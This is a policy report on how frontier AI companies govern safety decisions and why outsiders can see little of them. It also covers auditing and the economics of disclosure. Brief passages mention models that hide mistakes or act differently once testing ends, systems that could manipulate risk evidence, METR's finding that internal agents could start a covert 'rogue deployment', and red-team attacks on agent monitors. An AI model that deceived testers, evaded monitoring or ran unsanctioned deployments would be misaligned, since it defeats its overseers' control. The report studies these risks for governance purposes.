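# Why internal AI governance is hard to see from outside, and what outsiders can learn about it

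## What is internal AI governance, and which parts of it can outsiders see?

Internal AI governance is the people, rules, meetings and records a company uses to decide what risks its AI systems may pose. It matters most at frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train some of the most capable models of their time. Staff at these companies decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, to use inside the company and to release to customers. They rely heavily on the company's own tests. Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still takes place within the firms that build the models, even though technology companies have called for independent assessment.

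Regulators get more information from some other hazardous industries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must send trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. The paper argues that information about AI models used inside a company mostly gets out when the company chooses to disclose it.

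Most of what the public knows comes from a few types of company document. One is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve had some provision for accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside party. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

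A system card (some companies say model card) is a document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A risk report is a company's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose at a given time. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. The report must cover certain models that only the company's own staff use.

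Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built, often before release. Researchers define its scope differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts only systems that are available exclusively to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model. The wider definition seems more useful here, because a model can still pose risks inside the company after it goes on sale.

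### One model, from training to release

Take an imaginary model, M. Engineers train it and run interim tests as they go. A decision about risk can arise already at this point. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, while a model that reaches "Critical" capability needs them during development too. (The rules themselves move: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting this framework.)

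Staff start using M before it goes on sale. They may have it write code, help with research or check other models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, treats internal deployment as a separate phase between research and external deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that post, OpenAI employees can give a model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure during this phase. Charnock and colleagues report that before wide internal use of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend).

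Testers meanwhile look for dangerous capabilities. They might test whether M helps a novice make a known biological weapon, or whether it can carry out a cyberattack. They compare the results with the thresholds in the safety framework. Other teams use that comparison to choose safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned).

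The results and the proposed safeguards then go to an advisory body, which recommends a decision but cannot impose it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes recommendations that range from approving deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections. Executives make the decision, and the board or one of its committees oversees what they have done. If the executives approve, the company releases M with a system card, and staff watch for misuse and for failures that the tests missed.

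These stages overlap, and people return to an earlier one after a bad result. The table shows the typical case at a large developer. It combines published company policies, the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues discuss, and the inventory of internal records in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Some entries, especially on who reads what, are inferences from how large companies usually work.

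| Stage | Record normally made | Who normally sees it | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training logs, interim test results, plans for computing power | Research and engineering staff; executives in summary | Usually little before release, then a short description in the system card |
| Internal use | Access lists, usage logs, monitoring alerts, incident tickets | Teams that run and monitor the model; some regulators, through confidential summaries | Scattered statements in system cards, risk reports and blog posts |
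| Dangerous-capability tests | Raw results, transcripts, a report on capabilities | Testers, safety leads, the advisory body; sometimes outside evaluators | Selected scores with a summary |
| Choice of safeguards | Design documents, stress-test results, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Safeguard and security teams, the advisory body | A general description without details that an attacker could use |
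| Advisory review | Briefing papers, comments, a recommendation | Members of the body, executives, sometimes the board | The body's existence and role; sometimes its conclusion, seldom its discussion |
| Executive decision | Approval emails, tickets, a statement of reasons | Executives, the staff who carry out the decision, the board | The outcome; sometimes a summary of the reasons |
| Board oversight | Briefing papers, minutes | Directors, senior executives, company lawyers | The committee's existence and remit |
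| Release | System card; full and redacted versions of any risk report | Staff and selected outsiders (full version) | The model, the system card, the redacted risk report |
| Monitoring | System logs, dashboards, incident reports | Monitoring and security teams; regulators, for serious incidents | Incidents that the company or someone else makes public |

### Much about the model, little about the decision

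The right-hand column has the most detail on M itself (its scores, safeguards and failures) and the least on the steps from the advisory review to the board, where people weigh the evidence and decide what to do.

Confidentiality alone does not explain this. Homewood and colleagues list 24 sources of information that an outside reviewer could use and rate how confidential each one is. They rate only two as "public": what the company publishes, and access to the model through its programming interface. They rate board minutes and approval emails as medium, and give evaluation results the highest rating, along with system logs and the model's weights. Yet companies routinely publish summaries of evaluation results when they release a major model, and they have no similar routine for board minutes or approval emails.

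A company can disclose a finding about a model soon after reaching it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It said it had reached this conclusion only the night before. But outsiders cannot learn from a finding that a model may be dangerous who weighed that finding, what other responses they considered or whether anyone objected.

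Risk reports contain somewhat more. Anthropic commits to explaining in them why it believes the benefits justify the risks, and how it decided to deploy certain models internally between reports. The public still gets less information than the board does. Under Anthropic's procedure, colleagues comment on the draft report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. They then share the report, their decision and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic commits to publishing a redacted version of the report, but not the comments, where a reader would look for signs of disagreement.

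Companies write down their reasons for at least some releases, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks require them to explain in a report on the model why they went ahead. But reformers have not pressed hard for companies to disclose how they reached particular decisions. Under the heading of governance, Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which uses of internal models they prohibit, who has access, what behaviour they monitor and how often they review their practices. Their list does not include how the company came to approve a given deployment.

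Homewood and colleagues point out that even inside a company, directors, senior managers and employees on other projects may be unable to tell whether staff are following the safety framework. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, at least 200 employees receive the final risk report without redactions, other staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions, and the public receives a third version.

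### Three questions an outsider may ask

People who want to know whether a company's safety process works may be asking what the rule is, whether the company followed it, or whether it was adequate. Suppose M's developer adopts a rule like Anthropic's 24-hour window, so that nobody outside a small team may use a new model until testers have had a day with it. Anyone can read the rule if the company publishes it. To check whether staff followed it, an outsider would need the log or ticket entries showing when testing began and when other employees first got access. The outsider still couldn't tell from those entries whether a day is long enough to catch a model that behaves well under test and badly afterwards, because that depends on how good the tests are and how much risk one is prepared to accept.

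Any combination of answers is possible. A company can follow a poor rule, or it can break a good one and suffer no harm, in which case outsiders may never hear of it. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risk.

Even knowing which rules apply can be hard. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, so anyone judging a past decision must first establish which version was in force. OpenAI has two public documents, the Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) that covers its obligations under Californian and European law. Published rules also tend to be more specific about a company's structure than about its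 dealings with others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 75% for describing its governance structure and 10% for information-sharing, because OpenAI mentioned consulting government and industry bodies without specifying what it would tell them.

Vague wording is another problem, because it makes compliance nearly meaningless. Homewood and colleagues cite a clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy that says the company "may" seek outside expert advice before its final decisions. The company complies whether or not it seeks advice. They suggest stating the conditions that would trigger a consultation, which would give a reviewer something to check.

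Rules, compliance and adequacy also require different evidence. Public documents and organisation charts are enough to establish most rules. Checking compliance takes process records, interviews and logs. A published report is a weak substitute because, as Charnock and colleagues concede about their own proposals, a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, since a false statement leaves a written record that regulators could later use. Assessing adequacy takes technical evidence, as well as judgement on matters where experts disagree. Anthropic provides for separate reviews of compliance and adequacy. It commissions a roughly annual outside check of its main procedural commitments, which it describes as covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a clean result would not show whether the models are safe.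 For risk reports, it plans a review in which outsiders assess the strength of the company's reasoning.

### How outsiders learn anything

Outsiders have eight main routes to this knowledge, and each serves some of the three questions better than others.

Company documents are the best source for the rule, and they give the company's own account of the rest. Legal disclosures add what a developer must publish or file, although some of it goes to regulators in confidence. Ratings by outside groups compare companies, largely based on what those companies have published. Leaks and whistleblowers (insiders who report suspected wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, the board or the public) can reveal that a rule was broken when no official document mentions the breach, usually from one person's point of view.

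Courts and official inquiries can question people who would not otherwise answer, but only about the matters before them. Incident investigators reconstruct how safeguards performed in a real failure, which gives direct evidence of whether those safeguards were adequate, at least in that case.

In third-party assessments, people outside a company examine its models or practices. They can draw on non-public evidence, usually on terms the company has agreed to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided internal models and confidential information, and each could have withdrawn partway without the public finding out. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company for a time with access to its internal systems and staff, can test its practices directly. For example, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research,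 another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

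## Who decides that a model is safe enough, and why is responsibility hard to trace?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision, alone or with one other officer. Both companies' policies are clear about this, but less clear about who has to agree first, who can stop the chief executive, and who is responsible for a mistake made by someone lower in the company.

### OpenAI: a group advises, the chief executive decides

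OpenAI's advisory body is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, staff first send SAG a Capabilities Report with the test results and anything that affects how to read them. SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each of them, and the remaining risk. SAG then makes its recommendation.

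"OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Leadership can accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without SAG, since the framework expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A member who resisted a launch could therefore lose the seat within a year, though this is an inference from the rules, not a reported case.

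SAG has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm), and it has the final say when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. The second power may matter more than it seems, because a model outside the framework doesn't go through the rest of the process.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees all this. In an update on voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee's oversight covers major model releases. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The directors can therefore overrule the chief executive, but only if they hear about a problem in time. The framework gives the committee "visibility" but does not require its consent for a release.

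### Anthropic: two officers decide, and a trust looks on

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, has no standing advisory group. After colleagues have commented on a draft risk report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development or deployment.

The RSO is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. In 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, would take over the role from Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief technology officer. Under the current policy, the RSO approves relevant development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts for consistency with the policy, and oversees the policy's implementation, including whether it has enough resources. The RSO also interprets the policy and receives reports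 that someone has broken it.

This arrangement gives outsiders one office to ask about, but the same person applies the rules, interprets them and hears complaints about them. Anthropic has partly allowed for this by letting staff take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. When the complaint concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to choose some of the company's directors and eventually a majority. Since April 2026, the Trust has also had the right to request an outside review of a risk report, approve or reject the choice of outside reviewers, and receive regular briefings. But it normally receives a report only after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it.

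As an exception, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to proceed. Anthropic uses this term for cases where it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world, but wants to go ahead partly because rivals' models pose much of that risk anyway.

Someone first has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and Anthropic leaves judgement calls on interpretation to the RSO. An RSO who wanted to avoid the vote could understate its role. The board and the Trust would still receive the report and the internal comments, so they could object, though possibly after the company had acted.

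OpenAI handles the same temptation differently. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, which gives outsiders a chance to notice the decision. Anthropic's rule instead brings more people into the decision.

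### The chains compared

The table compares these two chains as the companies' main safety policies set them out.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | SAG, whose members leadership appoints | Internal experts, who draft the risk report; colleagues comment |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Who can overrule | The board, which may reverse a decision | The board and the Trust, by withholding approval, when marginal risk plays a major role; the policy has no other procedure for reversal |
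| Who hears of a breach | Whoever receives reports under a separate policy on raising concerns; the framework itself has no duty to tell the board | The RSO or another recipient; the board gets quarterly updates, and prompt notice of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk |
| What the company publishes about the decision | For major deployments: the scope of testing, the results and the reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary | A risk report every three to six months with the case for going ahead, and a later account of certain internal deployments |
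| Who can change the rules | Leadership, after a SAG recommendation | The board, in consultation with the Trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the RSO |

The other large developers' 2025 policies were less detailed on these points. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required approval from an appropriate governance body and gave three internal councils as examples, so a reader could not tell which would decide on a given model. Meta's Frontier AI Framework left the decision to a "leadership team" that could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 provided for individual "risk owners" in areas such as weapons and loss of control. Risk owners are useful for tracing responsibility, but they do not necessarily have the authority to stop a release. Companies revise these policies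 often, so any of the three may have changed its arrangements since.

The last row of the table may be the most important, because whoever can change a rule can also avoid following it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first such model, two weeks after Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Under the published rules, the leadership that must obey the halt also has the final say on the standard for lifting it, unless the board steps in, though Astra's safeguards may well have been adequate.

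### Where the trail goes cold

SAG's position makes it unclear what would count as a breach. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it makes SAG responsible for assessing whether they do, but leadership may accept any risk that remains. Suppose SAG finds the safeguards for M (the imaginary model of the previous section) too weak, and the chief executive releases it anyway. The text allows this to be read either as a breach, because the responsible body found the condition unmet, or as an authorised decision. Giving SAG binding authority would remove the ambiguity, but it would also let a small group of appointed employees block the whole company, and OpenAI evidently considered this option and decided against it.

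Overlapping bodies and documents also make responsibility harder to trace. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own section on who is responsible for managing risk, although OpenAI describes the older Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for legal compliance. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that this framework is weaker than Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, a decision about internal use could breach the scaling policy and still comply with the legal framework.

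Even a team's existence can be disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Outsiders who cannot settle that question are unlikely to find out who on the team signed off a given test.

Much of the vagueness comes from the word "we". Anthropic will delay a highly capable model under certain conditions "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Here "we" seems most likely to mean the chief executive and the RSO, but it could just as well mean the board. Public announcements have the same gap. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, and attributed the higher safety standard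 behind the delay to the company. Outsiders can easily verify the delay once enough time has passed, but it is much harder for them to learn who proposed it or whether anyone wanted a longer one.

Informal decisions leave even less of a record. Suppose the chief executive and the head of research agree on M's launch date in a private conversation, and the sales team tells customers. When SAG meets a week later, its members know that a delay would now be expensive and embarrassing, and they recommend release with some extra monitoring. The minutes accurately record a proper review and a unanimous recommendation, but not that the chief executive and the head of research had effectively made the decision beforehand.

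Both companies have rules about keeping records, but the rules don't fully cover exceptions. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports SAG receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. When leadership acts without SAG, there is no SAG reasoning to document, and the framework doesn't require leadership to keep an equivalent internal record. OpenAI should still publish its reasons for major deployments. Anthropic commits to either keeping to the safeguards its risk reports describe or reporting "noteworthy" deviations, usually in a later report. That reporting depends on staff recognising a deviation and somebody then deciding that it is noteworthy.

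Decisions during training are the least settled. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Two months later, OpenAI described a safety review at every stage from research to release and said the determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG. Outsiders can learn from this that reviews take place, but not which ones reach SAG.

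A commercial partner adds a second chain of approvals. If a cloud company sells M to its own customers, the developer may control the model while the partner controls the launch date, the user interface and part of the monitoring. Each may assume that the other has checked a particular safeguard. Anthropic's RSO reviews major deployment partnerships for this sort of reason, but does not control the partner's own approvals. OpenAI's earlier Deployment Safety Board was one attempt at a formal check, though its role in the rollout of GPT-4 was later disputed. OpenAI counted GPT-4 as the first deployment eligible for the board's review and said it would use the lessons in designing the Preparedness Framework.

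### The problem of many hands

This kind of difficulty is usually called "the problem of many hands", a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands*. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

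Thompson preferred to judge responsibility person by person, asking whether each person's act or failure to act contributed to the outcome and, if so, whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He rejected two common approaches. He objected to the hierarchical approach, which holds the person at the top responsible, because that person may have had little to do with what went wrong. He objected to the collective approach, which holds the whole organisation or everyone in it responsible, because it ignores large differences in what people did.

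Suppose M helps a criminal carry out a serious cyberattack, and an investigator gets every record. A tester had dropped a difficult test because time ran out. SAG's members noticed the gap but still recommended release. The chief executive read a one-page summary that left the gap out, and the directors never asked about testing. Nobody intended harm, and everyone can blame somebody else. Thompson's approach still gives the investigator questions to ask, such as whether the tester warned anyone about the missing test and whether an objection from SAG would have changed the outcome. If SAG's advice made the release more likely, its members cannot excuse themselves merely by saying that they only gave advice. The chief executive's ignorance is a good excuse only if a reasonable person in that job would not have asked for more.

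Thompson's idea fits the inside of an AI company fairly well, but the outsider's position less so. His problem would remain even with full disclosure, as the example shows, whereas much of what puzzles outsiders would disappear if they could read the approval emails. Treating missing records as a deep moral puzzle is a mistake that a company could find convenient. If the company's own policy gives one or two officers the job of approving a release, "many people were involved" is a poor answer to the question of who approved it.

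The published chains also have nearly the opposite problem to Thompson's, which is that too few people may be able to prevent a decision. At OpenAI, one person can accept the remaining risk over the advisers' objections, and at Anthropic, one officer holds most of the powers that the policy creates. Such a decision is easy to trace once the records are available.

Thompson did not have to consider contributors that are not people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section for Claude, the company's own model, to review the risk assessment. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates systems that do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be capable of manipulating the evidence. It seems unhelpful at present to ask whether ignorance excuses a model. It is more useful to ask which people chose to rely on its work and how they checked it.

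### What an internal audit could add

Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely use internal auditors to check whether staff follow the official chain. These auditors work for the organisation but report directly to its board, which is meant to protect them from the managers they examine. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that existing assurance at AI developers covers company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Outside evaluators mostly test particular capabilities and safeguards.

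Present arrangements differ partly in their reporting lines. OpenAI makes SAG responsible for overseeing the framework's implementation, so the group that runs much of the process also checks it. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of its policy's implementation, but the policy does not specify who conducts them or whether the reviewers report to the board.

Under the model that Gomez and colleagues describe, a chief audit executive studies the company's risks and proposes a plan of audits, which the board approves. To audit release decisions, the auditors might choose ten recent releases, including some internal ones, and compare the dates of test results, SAG's advice, final approval and first use. They would interview staff about any release whose paperwork came late. They would then report to the board, get managers to commit to fixes, and later check whether the fixes were made.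 Such an audit could expose the early launch date in the example above if a sales email or a candid employee revealed it.

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope of an audit into model, system and governance levels. Model-level audits check whether dangerous-capability tests and filters work as the company claims. They give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases, and go out of date quickly as attackers find new techniques. System-level audits cover access controls, logging and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who has the right to decide, how staff escalate concerns, and whether anyone overrides a release gate. They are the cheapest, and their findings last longest because committees change more slowly than models. They also bear most directly on tracing responsibility, though a company could pass one with an orderly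 process and bad tests. Gomez and colleagues consider combining all three levels the most resilient option and the most expensive.

It is hard to decide how often to audit AI companies. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so about three could pass between annual audits. Quarterly or continuous audits would keep up better, but they would interrupt the teams doing the safety work more often. It seems sensible to review board oversight yearly and check fast-changing safeguards much more frequently, and the paper favours varying the frequency in this way.

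Choosing an auditor involves another compromise. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company but depends on it for pay and promotion. An outside firm may be more independent, but hiring one gives more people access to sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal chief audit executive bring in outside specialists. Access can then vary by person and task, from organisation charts to system logs and code. Options for the most sensitive material include a secure "clean room" and time-limited access.

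The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assessing whether their risk processes are adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose who does this work and how to organise it.

Internal audit would do less to limit the chief executive's power. Auditors can tell directors that the chief executive ignored SAG, but they cannot stop the next release, and a board that trusts the chief executive may not act on the report. Jonas Schuett, whose earlier work Gomez and colleagues build on, doubted that auditors could easily stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. An audit also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. If SAG thought M's safeguards too weak and the chief executive thought them good enough, the auditors could establish that both had seen the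 same evidence, but that would not resolve the disagreement. Their report would normally go to the board and senior managers, so the public would not see the findings unless the company chose to publish them or the law required it to.

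## Why do companies keep their safety decisions private?

AI companies have several reasons for keeping safety decisions private. Most of these reasons justify withholding some facts about a decision from the public, but not everything about it. They also tend to matter less with a regulator or assessor who will keep the details confidential.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, quoted in Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), sixteen companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage risk. They made exceptions for disclosures that would increase risk and for those that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Even then, they should share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Neither exception covers withholding information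 to avoid lawsuits, protect frank internal debate or support the share price.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

A competitor could learn a lot from a company's training methods, its computing budget or the abilities of an unreleased model. Companies have a fair reason to keep these secret, but an outsider may need some of the same information to judge a model's risk. Reuters reported in October 2026, citing a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies, that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

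Suppose the testers of M, the imaginary model from earlier sections, find that a new training method has taught it to hide its mistakes. Publishing a full account might reveal the method. The company could still disclose that the testers found a serious problem, who approved the release, and whether the advisers objected, because this information would be of little use to a competitor. It could also show the method to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement, but it would have to trust the assessor not to share the method with a rival. This concern has also come up in negotiations with embedded evaluators.

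Security is the strongest reason for withholding technical details. A full account of how testers got M to help with a biological weapon would help other people do the same, and a list of gaps in the company's monitoring would help an attacker avoid it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for better transparency even about nonpublic models, but accepted that companies need not share everything, because transparency sometimes conflicts with security. Security justifies withholding methods and unfixed weaknesses, but not the overall result or the fact that two of the seven advisers wanted to wait, since knowing that wouldn't help an attacker.

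Confidential disclosure works fairly well for hazardous details, but everyone who holds them becomes another target for attackers. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. An assessor can avoid some of this risk by inspecting the most dangerous material at the company's offices without taking copies.

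Customer privacy justifies withholding what people type into a model and anything that identifies them. It gives little reason to withhold most decisions made before release, when the model has no customers. After release, a company can publish totals, such as how often a filter failed, without exposing anyone. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists user logs and safety incident reports among the data that only the companies have.

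Customers may not have agreed to let an assessor read the logs. Software that summarises conversations without revealing them can help. Anthropic has such a tool, called Clio, but Strauss and colleagues noted that it covered people who used the company's app, not businesses that used its models through the programming interface.

### Lawyers, colleagues and investors

Legal privilege lets a company refuse to disclose communications with its lawyers. In the United States, it covers the communications but not the underlying facts. If a lawyer advises on whether releasing an AI model could lead to lawsuits, the company may keep that advice private. But copying the lawyer into an email about failed tests does not make the test results privileged.

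A company that shows privileged legal advice to an outsider, even a regulator and even in confidence, may lose the right to withhold it from someone who sues. Regulators and assessors would usually do better to ask for the facts, not the advice. Facts and advice are harder to separate when a law firm runs the whole investigation, as WilmerHale did for OpenAI after the board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023.

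Fear of lawsuits also leads companies to keep documents other than legal advice private. An adviser's memo warning against releasing M could help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger. Strauss and colleagues accept that disclosing logs and training data may expose companies to liability, and think outside researchers will probably need legal safe harbours (protection from liability under agreed conditions) before they get proper access. The fear is rational for the company, but it is a weak justification for secrecy because courts often need evidence of fault to compensate people harmed by a product. Disclosing documents to a regulator would reduce the fear only if plaintiffs could not then get them from the regulator.

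Protecting candour is a better reason for privacy. An engineer who thinks M's safeguards are weak might soften the point in a memo if a journalist could later quote it. That is a reason to keep names, drafts and word-for-word discussion private for some time, but not to withhold the recommendation, the main arguments or the fact that people disagreed. The US Federal Reserve, whose decisions move markets, publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years.

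An assessor could read the discussion without publishing it, although staff may hold back in front of an assessor too. Secrecy can also make candour less useful, because a chief executive can more easily ignore an objection that nobody outside the meeting will hear about, especially if confidentiality agreements stop employees from repeating it.

A company's reputation matters more when it is about to sell shares. Reuters described the AI companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major public offerings, and news that advisers had opposed a release could lower the share price. Some silence is ordinary legal caution, since American securities law limits how companies may promote themselves around an offering. But the law also requires them to tell investors about material risks, which could well include a serious safety problem. A private report to a safety regulator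 would spare the company embarrassment but leave investors uninformed. From the public's point of view, protecting the share price is the weakest reason for keeping safety decisions private.

A company also needs no reason to keep quiet about something that no law, contract or promise requires it to disclose. Publishing takes work and invites criticism. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes an analyst who gave OpenAI credit for sharing its biological-risk tests, but could not tell from them whether the o1-preview model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell. OpenAI would have avoided that criticism if it had published nothing. A company that discloses alone also gives information to its rivals and gets none back. Requiring all large developers to disclose would remove that disadvantage, and where publication would be harmful,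 they could be required to inform a regulator instead.

### Why internal use is the hardest part to see

Stix and colleagues called parts of their analysis in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) speculative because they found so little public information about how companies use AI models internally. Once a company sells a model, customers and researchers can try it out, and the company's reputation suffers if it fails. These pressures are much weaker when only employees use the model. Employees may also use versions without the usual safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that follows every instruction, including harmful ones. This makes it useful for research but unsuitable for sale.

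A company may also want to keep its best model to itself. Stix and colleagues argue that a model that can do the work of AI researchers could be worth more inside the company than on the market. If they are right that the first company to build such a system could win most of the market, a company would also gain by hiding its progress.

Stix and colleagues had limited evidence for long periods of internal use. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a tool for generating speech, in late 2022, and the public learned of it in early 2024. These delays mean that a model can be in use for a year or more before outsiders hear of it, but they don't show that OpenAI was hiding a danger. Stix and colleagues commend its caution over Voice Engine, and many critics want companies to spend longer testing before release.

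Stix and colleagues propose that a company write a system card before internal use and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. This would address most concerns about trade secrets and security, because the company would not have to publish the card.

Four companies opened their internal models to METR for an assessment. Its main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. A year earlier, Stix and colleagues could discuss that kind of scenario only in the abstract. METR also tested Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and, in March 2026, reported new vulnerabilities in part of it. METR later ran the same kind of test at OpenAI.

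However, the companies took part voluntarily, and METR acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The new information, like the companies' own documents, includes little about why a company decided to start using a model internally.

### What silence tells an outsider

Outsiders might try to draw conclusions from the secrecy itself. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller promises "at least six apples", a sensible buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer assumes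 the box is empty.

Suppose that three AI companies have safety processes of quality 90, 60 and 30. Customers would pay each company that amount if they could tell the companies apart, but they know only the three values. If all three companies stay silent, customers pay each of them the average, 60. The best company can earn more by proving that its quality is 90. Customers would then pay the other two 45 each, the average of 60 and 30, so the middle company gains by revealing its 60. Only the worst company is then silent, so customers know its quality is 30. Economists call this process unraveling.

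In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". His result requires that communication is free and that the buyer can detect any withholding. Later economists dropped these assumptions one at a time.

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) explains the model as part of a more general theory. Suppose that disclosure costs each company 20, perhaps because it gives away trade secrets. The best company still discloses, and keeps 70. The middle company would keep only 40 if it disclosed, which is less than the 45 that customers pay a silent company when two are silent. The middle and worst companies therefore stay silent, and customers can no longer tell a mediocre company from a bad one.

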